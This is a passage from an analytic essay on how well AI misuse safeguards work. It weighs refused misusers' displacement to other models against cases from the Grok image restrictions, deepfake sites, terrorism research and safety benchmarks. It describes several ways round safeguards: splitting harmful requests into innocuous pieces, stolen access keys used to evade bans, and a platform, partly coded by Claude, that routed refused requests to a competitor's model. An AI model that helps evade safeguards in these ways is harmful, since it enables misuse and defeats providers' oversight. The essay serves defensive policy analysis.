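| Experts | 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | | 2,800 | 1,130 | 773 |

The safeguard prevents about 773 of 2,800 units of harm, or 28%. Ignoring displacement would put the figure at 1,130 units, or 40%, so switching removes nearly a third of the apparent benefit. Most of the remaining benefit comes from opportunists, even though each of them does little harm.

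### Which numbers matter most

Displacement reduces the safeguard's benefit most where the safeguard stops the most harm. If *d* × *r* rises by 0.1, the net harm prevented falls by 72 units among the opportunists, 36 among the semi-skilled and only 5 among the experts. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Harm avoided | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 773 | 28% |
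| Every stopped semi-skilled misuser switches | 687 | 25% |
| Every substitute is as harmful as the original | 612 | 22% |
| Every stopped opportunist switches | 521 | 19% |
| Every stopped misuser of any class switches | 435 | 16% |
| 90% of stopped opportunists switch to something equally harmful | 233 | 8% |

The last row shows what might happen if one company tightened its safeguards while those of an equally good free chatbot stayed the same. The company's safeguards would still stop 80% of opportunists' attempts, so its own records would look as impressive as before.

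A better safeguard against experts adds little in this example. If it stopped half of their attempts instead of a twentieth, it would avoid 25 units instead of 2.5, because the experts it stopped would all switch to a substitute that is almost as harmful. If the substitute were only half as harmful as the original, the same safeguard would avoid 250 units. Hardening a model against experts is therefore most worthwhile when the model can do something that no freely available model can.

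The conclusion also depends on how harm is spread across the classes. If each expert attempt did 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, the safeguard would still prevent as much harm among the opportunists, but that would be only about 1% of the total harm (1,020 of 101,800 units).

The people newly stopped by a stricter safeguard are probably more determined than those the old one stopped. Suppose the safeguard's success rate against opportunists rises from 80% to 90%, which stops 90 more attempts. If 30% of the people newly stopped switch, as before, this avoids another 76.5 units of harm. If 60% switch because they are more persistent, it avoids 63. Each further step in making jailbreaks harder may therefore prevent a little less harm than the one before.

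The formula leaves out diffusion of benefits, which would make a safeguard look better, and the trouble that refusals cause honest users, which would make it look worse. It also omits what a provider learns by monitoring use. When a misuser moves from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model run at home, the provider can't see the next attempt or warn anybody about it.

### What refused misusers did next

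The broadest evidence comes from the cybercrime forums, where people turned to weaker open-weight models as jailbreaks became scarce. In the formula, *d* was fairly high but *r* was low.

Hughes and colleagues think this friction hindered large-scale misuse because a large operation takes time to build, and that work is wasted if the jailbreak it relies on soon stops working. They compare safeguards to "whack-a-mole" policing, which seems futile each time a service reappears but can still keep the trade from growing.

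This is plausible, but their data also fit an explanation that gives safeguards less credit. Beginners got little help with hacking from AI, and experienced programmers mostly wanted ordinary code, for which they may not have needed a jailbreak. If the models had little to offer these people, cybercrime would have stayed much the same with or without safeguards. The forum evidence can't easily distinguish this from the effect of making jailbreaks harder.

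Individual cases show how determined people respond to safeguards. When a model refused a task, the hacker in the Talos logs finished it with an uncensored one, so the safeguard caused only a short delay. Biasini doesn't say how many others switched models or gave up, so we can't tell from this case how often either happens.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which the company saw some of what happened after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without it. The user's reports described a much larger programme with hundreds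 of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on its own machines.

The campaign seems to have had almost no effect. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, posts on X that typically got no response, and a cartoon seen 108 times. ChatGPT's refusal may not explain this, because the user also reported that social media platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI's report describes another operation in which ChatGPT wrote seven posts in one batch. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57, and the difference seems to have come mainly from how many followers each account had. So a better plan from ChatGPT might not have helped the campaign against Takaichi much.

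The user switched models for one step of the work and came back for another. Switching is easy for people who already use several models, as some other operators in the report did. Coming back was a mistake, because OpenAI would have known much less about the campaign if the user had stayed away.

Some misusers don't switch models after a refusal. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a Russian-speaking operator who wanted tools for stealing passwords. ChatGPT refused the direct requests, so the operator used it for less obviously harmful pieces of the work and probably assembled them elsewhere. In a count of refusals, this case would look like a success, although the operator got much of the help they wanted. In the formula, this person lowers *q* and isn't counted in *d*.

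People who misuse AI may also settle for a less protected model from the same company. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's more heavily safeguarded models. The safeguards may have pushed hackers towards the other models, or hackers may have chosen those models because they were cheaper, more familiar or good enough. In some of these cases, the hackers also stole their victims' AI access keys, which gave them a way around a ban. Hackers used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

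### Grok before and after its restrictions

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the case of Grok's sexualised images on X. Users made them by replying to a photograph and asking Grok to alter it. The New York Times (2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

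Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making a sexual fake used to take several steps: finding a tool, uploading a picture of the victim, generating the image in private and then publishing it somewhere. On X, the tool and often the photograph were already there, and Grok posted its answer publicly, so a user could complete the whole crime script with a one-sentence request. The fourteen-fold rise in images therefore fits the claim that easy opportunities create offenders, although plenty of the images were harmless and Musk's post advertised the feature as well as demonstrating it.

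xAI, the company behind Grok, then made it harder again. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A subscription costs money and usually leaves a payment record, so this raised both effort and risk. On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

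AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images on X from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. The second measurement came after the paywall and around the time of the announcement, so we can't tell from it which change did more. Some users may also have stopped because of the public outcry, or because they had tired of the joke.

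We also can't work out the number of revealing images from their share alone, because it depends on how many images Grok posted in total. Grok was posting about 35,000 images a day before the surge, and half of that is 17,500. At the early-January rate of 490,000 a day, 10% would have been 49,000. The paywall probably cut the total a lot, in which case the number of revealing images fell too, but we can't say by how much without a daily total for mid-January.

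Users also had an obvious alternative, because the paywall did not apply to the separate Grok app, which still made pictures for people without a subscription. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could produce much more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok user content it analysed in mid-January. Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult material, so some of this content may not have shown any real person.

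The value of *r* is hard to estimate for someone who moved from X to the app. The app's images could be more explicit, which makes the substitute more harmful. But the app did not automatically post them under the victim's photograph, so anyone who wanted to humiliate the victim publicly had to post them separately, and some presumably never did. Nobody tracked how many of the people stopped on X made the same request on the app.

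Some abuse on X continued. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. In 50,041 of them, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still examine. A language model flagged possible sexual images of real people, and one researcher checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of these conversations. Excluding 57 cases in which users said the picture was of themselves lowers the share to 2.94%.

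These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because AI Forensics counted people in minimal clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted how often Grok carried out a request to sexualise a real person. The Fontana study has no data from before the restrictions. It also leaves out refused requests and 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, possibly because X had removed the worst ones. Even if all of those conversations had been abusive, the share would still have been under 6%.

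The remaining abuse was quite concentrated. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for about a fifth, or roughly 34 images each, in a sample that covered only part of what Grok posted. Banning repeat requesters might prevent a lot of harm, at least until they opened new accounts. The pattern is also consistent with a safeguard that deterred casual users but not committed ones, though repeat requesters may have accounted for just as large a share in early January.

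### When a deepfake site closes

Closing a website where people share sexual deepfakes is a different kind of measure, because it doesn't affect the tools for making them. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest such sites, shut down on 5 May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. A week earlier the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

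Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, estimated the combined effect of these events on three other sites. They compared each site's deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections whose combined activity had tracked the deepfake section's before the events. They treated any later gap between the two as the effect. If the events had deterred people, activity in the deepfake section should have fallen below the control's.

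Posting went up instead. A section for fakes on a large forum, which the researchers call Website A, gained an average of 737 posts a week over its control. The "AI-generated" category on Website B gained 103, and the adult requests board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained 3,294. Two older categories on Website B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board and found that 86% asked somebody to make a sexual fake. Most of these seemed to concern private people, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

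Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the results as displacement, but the increase in posts seems too large for that. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over seven years, or about 134 posts a week. It may have been busier towards the end, but Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. Even if every contributor had moved there and posted as often as before, most of the increase would have come from somewhere else.

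Better image generators are a likely cause, since they would have increased posting in the deepfake sections but had little effect on the ordinary pornography used as controls. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the increase to the law or the closure. Activity on Website A began to rise relative to the controls in mid-March, before either event, when British rules for such sites were also coming into force. 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April and returned three days before the vote in Congress. The study is good evidence that the law's passage and the closure did not reduce deepfake activity on these sites. It is much weaker evidence of how many people moved, and it does not show that the closure made things worse.

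Earlier moves are easier to trace. After Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a community with more than 90,000 subscribers, many members went to MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). That site had opened within about a week of the ban. The files that adapt an image model to one person's face can also move. When CivitAI, a site for sharing such files, banned deepfakes of real people, about 5,000 of these files reportedly reappeared on Hugging Face (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). Once one person copies a file, everyone else has a substitute, though they may not use it.

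People who post on a deepfake forum have usually already found a tool and learned to use it, or found someone who will make deepfakes for them. Many of Grok's users had only typed a reply. We should expect forum users to switch to an alternative much more often than Grok's users, so the forum cases are a poor guide to what happens when a mainstream chatbot starts refusing requests.

### Friction for most, little protection against the rest

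In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) is more pessimistic about safeguards than the forum researchers are, and argues that it is "not practical" to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. People can phrase a request in endless ways and models behave unpredictably, so filters and training will always miss something. Removing an open-weight model's trained refusals barely reduces its performance, and nobody can recall the model after its release. Safeguards can at best push sophisticated users onto open-weight models, where they have to supply their own computing power and get slightly worse results.

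Rescorla counts well-funded attackers as "sophisticated" even if they have no particular expertise in AI, since they can buy it. The group is larger than the word suggests, but it still excludes most harassers and small-time fraudsters, who have neither the money nor the patience.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective", and Hughes and colleagues accept that they cannot deter motivated attackers. Both views would be right in the invented example, where the safeguard prevents 68% of the harm from opportunists and 0.25% of the harm from experts. They differ over what deserves attention next: Hughes and colleagues want the industry to keep working on safeguards, along with other measures, while Rescorla wants policymakers to concentrate on limiting the damage after misuse has happened. The first approach has more to offer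 if large numbers of casual misusers cause most of the harm, and Rescorla's has more to offer if a few capable attackers cause most of it.

The case for friction could also weaken as open-weight models improve and *r* rises. If sellers make these models as easy to use as an ordinary chatbot, *d* will rise too. Opportunists would then start to behave like the semi-skilled people in the table.

### When rivals have no safeguards

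A company could argue that its safeguards are pointless if a competitor offers an equally good model without them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, made some allowance for this. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledged the change and judged that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. AI companies often revise these documents, so the current wording may differ.

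The formula shows that a safeguard can prevent more harm when competing chatbots have it too. Suppose two equally good chatbots each receive 100 requests that would each do one unit of harm, and a safeguard stops 80% of them. If only one chatbot has the safeguard and 90% of the people it stops switch to the other, the safeguard prevents 8 units of harm (80 × (1 − 0.9)). If both have it, 160 requests fail. If 90% of those people then switch to an open-weight model that is half as harmful, the safeguards prevent 88 units (160 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5)).

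The first company's safeguard looks almost worthless until the second company adopts one. A company that drops its safeguard because a rival has none gives up only 8 units at first, but it also makes any safeguard the rival later adopts almost worthless. Each company could use the other's lack of a safeguard to justify having none itself.

The argument is also weaker for opportunists than for experts. In the invented figures at the start, an expert always switches to a rival's unprotected model, so the safeguard prevents no harm. An opportunist may not bother to switch, or may not know which rival is more permissive, in which case a safeguard prevents some harm even if only one model has it.

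### Reading safeguards from prices

Hughes and colleagues propose tracking what sellers charge for forbidden images, which would provide a measure that doesn't depend on companies' records. People don't usually pay for something they can easily make themselves, so a market for these images suggests that safeguards are stopping at least some people from making them. If safeguards fail, the market should shrink or disappear, as the trade in sexual fakes might have done while Grok was making them for free.

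The forum advertisement from 2023 shows what the data would look like. The seller offered one image for $1, ten for $8, fifty for $40 and ninety for $75. Each image cost 80 cents in the packages of ten and fifty, but about 83 cents in the largest. The seller probably chose round numbers without working out what each picture cost to make. We can't learn much about safeguards from one advertisement, but we might from hundreds posted over several years.

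Prices can also be a poor measure of how strong safeguards are. Criminal chatbots were generally cheaper in 2026 than in 2023, even though forum members found jailbreaks harder to come by over much of this period. Cheaper computing, better open-weight models and more competition between sellers could all have lowered prices while safeguards improved. Some sellers were swindlers who never delivered a product, so their prices aren't evidence of how hard one is to make.

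A safeguard that discourages customers as well as sellers could reduce sales without raising the price. On darknet drug markets, sales fell for nine weeks after Operation Onymous while prices hardly moved.

A better index would subtract the price of a similar permitted output from the price of a forbidden one. Suppose a seller charges $1 for a sexual fake, and an ordinary image of the same quality costs 10 cents. The premium is 90 cents. If cheaper computing lowers the ordinary price to 2 cents and the seller now charges 92 cents, the seller's price has fallen by 8% but the premium hasn't changed. Researchers would also have to check that sellers delivered. Buying sexual fakes of unsuspecting people would be unethical, so researchers would need test requests that models refuse but that hurt nobody, such as fakes of adults who had agreed to take part.

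### What nobody has measured

No one has yet published an estimate of *d* or *r* for any class of AI misuser. To estimate *d*, somebody would have to find out whether people gave up, tried again, or went elsewhere after a refusal, but each company sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because the user came back and mentioned it, which most people who switch have no reason to do.

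AI providers could get part of the answer by working together. One provider could introduce a stricter safeguard to randomly chosen groups of accounts over several weeks, as software companies often do with new features. Other providers could then count how many people from each group opened accounts with them or made similar requests, matching customers by scrambled phone numbers or payment details. If people with the stricter safeguard did so more often than those without it, the difference would estimate how much the safeguard caused switching between hosted models. The estimate would miss everyone who switched to running an open-weight model at home, and companies would have to share information about customers who had mostly done nothing wrong.

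Estimating *r* is harder because it requires knowing what happened to victims. A fraudster who switches to a weaker model may reach fewer people, or just as many by working longer hours. For sexual fakes, helplines and police forces could record which tool made each image when they can tell. If reports involving Grok fell after a restriction and reports involving other tools rose by half as much, one half would be a first rough estimate of *d* × *r*.

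## Do the theories hold for terrorists and states?

In the invented example of 1,000 attempts at misuse, ten experts threatened more harm than 900 opportunists, and the safeguard hardly affected the experts. Real harm may be even more concentrated. If a few determined attackers could cause most of the damage that AI models make possible, a safeguard that discourages thousands of bored teenagers and small-time fraudsters would leave most of the danger in place. This objection is more serious than the one about root causes, because it could be right even if all of criminologists' findings about burglars are true.

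Terrorism is a good test of opportunity theories because terrorists have strong motives, some are willing to die, and researchers have argued for decades about what terrorists do when governments block one kind of attack.

### Whether terrorists look for opportunities

Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman argue in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006) that terrorists choose among opportunities as other offenders do. Terrorists look for a target's weak points when they plan an attack, so security forces should look for them first, then protect vulnerable targets, control weapons and other tools, and change the everyday conditions that make attacks possible. The book goes through suicide bombing step by step, much as Cornish did with joyriding.

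Clarke and Newman also co-wrote *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016), a study of the barrier that Israel began building in the West Bank in 2002. They reject the claim that terrorists' motives are too strong for obstacles to matter. Suicide and murder also involve strong motives, they argue, yet both depend heavily on whether gas or a gun is at hand. The comparison with suicide is only partly convincing, because suicidal crises often pass, while an armed group can pursue the same aim for decades.

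The barrier provides more direct evidence. Israel's security agency counted 5,180 attacks from the Palestinian territories in 2001 and 2002, which killed 603 people. Perry and colleagues found that suicide bombings and other attacks fell as sections of the barrier opened, with little sign of displacement. In some places terrorists turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning. However, the barrier came with patrols, checkpoints and military activity on both sides, so the study can't isolate the effect of the barrier itself. Attacks had also risen suddenly just before construction began and might have partly subsided anyway, though Perry and colleagues doubt that outside events explain the fall.

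### Hijacking after metal detectors

Aircraft hijacking is the best-studied case. In 1969 people tried to hijack 39 flights from American airports. In January 1973 those airports installed metal detectors. Within about a month, the government had also put police at passenger checkpoints and agreed with Cuba that each country would return or prosecute hijackers. That year people tried to hijack only two flights from American airports.

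*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed 826 hijacking attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985. The researchers classed only 123 as terrorist, meaning that the hijackers made political, religious or similar demands. Many of the others wanted a ransom or a free trip to Cuba. The researchers estimated how quickly one attempt followed another before and after the measures of early 1973. Their results imply that the rate of non-terrorist attempts fell by about 63%. The estimated fall for terrorist attempts was 47%, but it was not statistically significant.

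Dugan and colleagues' figures are too imprecise to support their conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijacking attempts. Their estimate for terrorists is compatible with anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise, and they acknowledge that the difference between terrorists and other hijackers is weak evidence. Geography could also explain that difference. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where security changed most abruptly, while other countries introduced metal detectors gradually. For hijackings of all kinds that began outside the United States, the estimated fall was 48%, almost the same as for terrorists. So terrorists may have responded to the new security much as other hijackers in the same places did.

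*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* (Bocchino) reports that Enders described this as one-for-one substitution. A 2006 review, summarised on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, pooled five studies of airport security. It found that hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no significant change overall. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are hardly independent.

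Total counts of attacks can't show who switched from one kind to another. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) illustrates the substitution with data in which a flight diverted to Cuba by someone seeking asylum can count as an international terrorist incident. An asylum seeker who can't board a plane with a gun has no reason to kidnap a diplomat instead. If metal detectors stopped asylum seekers while unrelated groups elsewhere took up kidnapping, it would look from the totals as if terrorists had switched when nobody had. Perry and colleagues criticise Enders and Sandler on similar grounds, arguing that different attacks need different skills and serve different purposes, and that terrorist groups around the world are not one organisation.

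Still, some groups probably did switch to kidnapping. A group that wanted publicity, money or the release of prisoners could also get these from a kidnapping, so the theory of choice-structuring properties predicts displacement in that case. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler add that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. Where groups replaced each hijacking with a kidnapping, the metal detectors may therefore have increased harm, even though they stopped many hijackers who had no similar alternative.

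### Whether protection makes attacks deadlier

Attackers who stay with a protected target might use more force to get through. Henda Hsu and David McDowall tested this on aviation and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001, as described in the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017). They found no increase in attacks that caused at least one casualty. This is reassuring about typical attacks, but their measure counts an attack that kills one person the same as an attack that kills a thousand, so the study could miss a change in the size of the worst attacks.

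*Suicide attacks and hard targets*, which covers at least 22,000 attacks between 1970 and 2016, found that terrorists used suicide attacks more often against well-protected targets and succeeded with them more often there. This suggests that some terrorists respond to an obstacle by accepting the attacker's death. The finding is consistent with Hsu and McDowall, because terrorists can match their method to the target without attacks on that target getting deadlier over time.

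The evidence from after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is mixed. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found that attacks on American targets fell both at home and abroad, which is the opposite of displacement. But *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), by the same researchers, found that the share of attacks abroad that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. At those shares, the number of attacks abroad would have to fall by 64% to keep the number of fatal ones constant. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan account for much of the change, though the share rose by 18 percentage points even without them.

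These studies suggest that terrorists respond to obstacles and often don't find an equally good alternative. They are much less reassuring about the rare attackers who do find one. From 1992 to 1999 nobody tried to hijack a flight from an American airport, and the only attempt in 2000 failed. Judged by hijackings alone, airport security looked as good as it ever had just before the attacks of September 2001. Perry and colleagues call those attacks adaptation rather than displacement, because the hijackers were not the people whom the 1973 measures had stopped. That is a fair defence of the measures, but defenders have to prepare for both adaptation and displacement.

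### Scientists with laboratories

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report show how people who already have expertise, colleagues, equipment and institutional support respond to an AI provider's safeguards. They are not evidence about terrorists, because nobody has established that these scientists meant harm.

| Research | Institutional access | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Virologists who planned to work at a military research institute | A filter blocked the request; Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days |
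| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | A credible institution, probably with virus samples | Filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on viruses related to smallpox | A state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities | The filter allowed it; Anthropic later banned the account |
| A catalogue of venoms, with a stated medical purpose | A state-supported programme | The filter mostly allowed it; Anthropic banned the account for use from an unsupported region |
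| Redesign of toxins | A national research programme | As for the venoms |

In the first case, displacement took the scientists no effort. They used Claude through a platform that served dozens of researchers, and the platform's developer built a system that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this system, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The developer had to solve the problem only once for all those customers, so the amount of effort a single user would make can be a poor guide to what an organisation will do.

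The bird flu case is more encouraging. The researcher was patient, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters left only older or smaller models available for the work. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. In terms of the earlier formula, the researcher switched to something much less useful. Anthropic couldn't see whether the researcher was also using another company's model.

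Anthropic designed its biological filter mainly to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons, but the users in the other three cases were professionals whose work could lead to either medicines or weapons. In the last two cases, the filter hardly hindered them. Anthropic said it banned those two users because of their location rather than their research, so a scientist doing the same work in a supported country might have kept the account.

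Anthropic concludes that providers should offer advanced biological help only through programmes for trusted users. This should work well against impostors, but an identity check would have confirmed that the people in these cases were scientists at real institutions. A provider would therefore also have to judge the institution and what it intends to do with the research, and software companies have little experience of doing that.

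Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and techniques. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims can't be verified. Anthropic also reports that a 30-day search for activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so dangerous work seems to be the exception even among users linked to these institutions.

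### A state with many ways in

The operators of the suspected Russian espionage campaign in the same report could put in a great deal of effort. They had their own malware for computers and phones, a system for imitating government login pages, and a separate one for taking over messaging accounts. They broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then targeted guests connected with Ukraine. They also spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a drone's vision system.

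A group committed to a particular target will not abandon it just because one model refuses to help. It can use another model, write the code itself or attack a supplier, and a state usually has the extra time this takes.

AI can also weaken defences that work by making attacks take more effort. When security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, the attackers normally have to rebuild it, which takes skilled people away from other work. In this operation AI agents did the rebuilding, and Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders. If so, a model can let a group do more work than its skilled people could do alone, and an obstacle that would have delayed the same group for a month in 2024 might now delay it for only a day.

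### Why averages fail for catastrophic harm

Researchers can evaluate burglary prevention because burglaries are common, each does limited damage, and a town can recover from those that still happen, but none of this is true of catastrophic misuse.

There are too few past events to estimate how often mass-casualty attacks with AI help would happen. If nobody carried one out for four years, that would rule out only an annual chance above about 53%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Annual chances of one in five and one in a million would both fit that record.

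Losses from terrorism are also heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events can account for most of the total. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler list six notorious attacks. The five later ones, in Madrid, Beslan, London, Mumbai and Paris, killed between 56 and 333 people each, or 177 on average. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000, about 77% of the total for all six, and including them raises the average to nearly 650. The six attacks are not a representative sample, but they show how wrong an estimate can be if the data leave out the worst case.

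Standard measures can misclassify such a case. In the American aviation data that Dugan and colleagues used, a hijacking counts as successful if the hijacker reaches a destination and avoids immediate death or arrest. By that definition, all four hijackings on 11 September were failures.

Finally, a single successful attempt may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 100 people each try once and a safeguard has an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If the safeguard stops 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is still 63%, and at 99.9% it is about 10%. Improving a safeguard from 90% to 99% would prevent nine tenths of the ordinary fraud that previously got through, but it would make a catastrophe of this kind only somewhat less likely.

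The number of attempts matters just as much, though. If the safeguard stops 99% of attempts, reducing the number of people who try from 100 to ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 10%. Discouraging half-committed people is therefore worthwhile even when the potential harm is catastrophic, provided some of them could have succeeded.

### What still works against determined attackers

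Crime scripts remain useful because a catastrophic attack usually has many steps. An attacker may need materials, equipment, skilled helpers, tests and a way to reach the victims, and an AI model can help with only some of these. If a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has about an 11% chance of success. If a supplier's checks reduce the chance at one step to 40%, the plan's chance of success halves, even if the model answers all the attacker's questions.

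This is less reassuring when the attacker is a state laboratory, which has already completed several of the steps legally. Determined attackers can also repeat a step that fails. A weapons cell in northern Yemen, another of Anthropic's September cases, test-fired a guided rocket it had developed with Claude's help. The test apparently failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong.

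But each repeated attempt also gives someone another chance to notice. If an attempt has a 5% chance of alerting investigators, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of doing so. An attacker willing to do the extra work may still worry about being caught. In the case of the virologists' platform, blocking a single request did not stop the research, but it led Anthropic to a service with dozens of users, and the company passed its findings to governments and other AI labs.

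Detection is less useful when it comes late. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell, its members had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. Delaying an attacker helps only if defenders use the time, for example to develop a vaccine or fix vulnerable software.

Enders proposes cutting off terrorists' money, weapons and recruits instead of guarding particular targets, because a group with fewer resources is less able to carry out attacks of any kind. A general-purpose AI model is more like a resource than a target, so this argument supports safeguards on models, but only for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

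### Which attacker to assume

It is right to assume a typical attacker when harm comes from many separate acts and people can recover from those that succeed. If a single success could do more harm than all the ordinary misuse a safeguard prevents, and nobody could undo that harm, the safeguard should be judged against a worst-case attacker instead.

We often can't settle the choice by expected harm alone. Suppose ordinary fraud with a model costs $1 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the annual chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 100, its expected cost is $10 billion a year, ten times that of the fraud. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $100 million, a tenth that of the fraud. We can't tell from present evidence which figure is closer to the truth, and underestimating the chance would be a much worse mistake than overestimating it.

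| Harm | Attacker to assume | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and small-scale fraud | Typical | Many small losses; most offenders have limited patience |
| Sexual fakes and harassment | Typical, with separate attention to repeat offenders | Severe for each victim, but casual users can cause much of the total |
| Data theft and extortion | Skilled professional | Losses per attack can be large, and offenders will work for weeks |
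| Espionage | State-backed group | Few attackers, each with many alternatives; detection matters more than refusal |
| Weapons that could kill thousands, or attacks on essential services on a similar scale | Worst case | One success may be enough, and past events can't show how likely it is |

In planning for the worst case, a provider should consider the attacker who could do the most additional harm with the model's help, and assume that attacker has plenty of time, money and access to other models. This is not necessarily the most skilled attacker. A government laboratory full of virologists might get little from a model beyond faster administrative work, while a group with money and equipment but no virologist might get the expertise it lacks.

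Applying this standard to every request would be a mistake. In the biological cases, dangerous research can closely resemble medical research, so a filter strict enough for the worst case will also refuse honest scientists. A filter that strict is justified to keep a pandemic weapon out of reach, but not to prevent a badly written phishing email.

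## What attackers should a safety benchmark assume?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Benchmarks for misuse usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model ends up answering. If a jailbreak gets a model to answer 30 of 200 harmful requests, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on the model, but also on how skilled the testers were, how long they kept trying and what they counted as an answer. A benchmark should assume typical attackers for harms that people can recover from and worst-case attackers for catastrophes, so its designers have to decide which kind of attacker they mean.

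### What an attack success rate leaves out

HarmBench, published in 2024, compared 18 attack methods on a common list of 510 harmful behaviours. Some of the methods needed access to the model's internal workings, which a customer of a hosted chatbot doesn't have. StrongREJECT, from the same year, argued that many tests counted useless answers as successes. It scored answers on how specific and convincing they were, and found that jailbreaks that got past refusals often made the answers worse. AgentHarm, also from 2024, tests whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools. In October 2025 the industry consortium MLCommons published a benchmark that compares how safely each model behaves with and without jailbreaks.

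Other tests measure ability and leave out refusals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) relies on two of them. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid bounties.

| Benchmark | Attacker it seems to assume | What counts as success | Comparison with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
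| HarmBench | Someone who can run automated attacks, in some cases with access to the model's internals | The answer shows the harmful behaviour | None in the score |
| StrongREJECT | Someone who already has a jailbreak | A specific and convincing answer | None |
| AgentHarm | Someone who wants a whole task done, with or without a jailbreak | The model completes the steps | None |
| MLCommons | Someone who already has a jailbreak | An unsafe answer | None, apart from the same model without a jailbreak |
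| Cybench | Someone whom the model never refuses | A solved puzzle | The fastest human team's time |
| BountyBench | Someone whom the model never refuses | A flaw found, exploited or repaired | The size of the bounty, as a rough guide |

The second column is mostly inference from how each test works. None of the six specifies how much time or money a misuser would spend before giving up.

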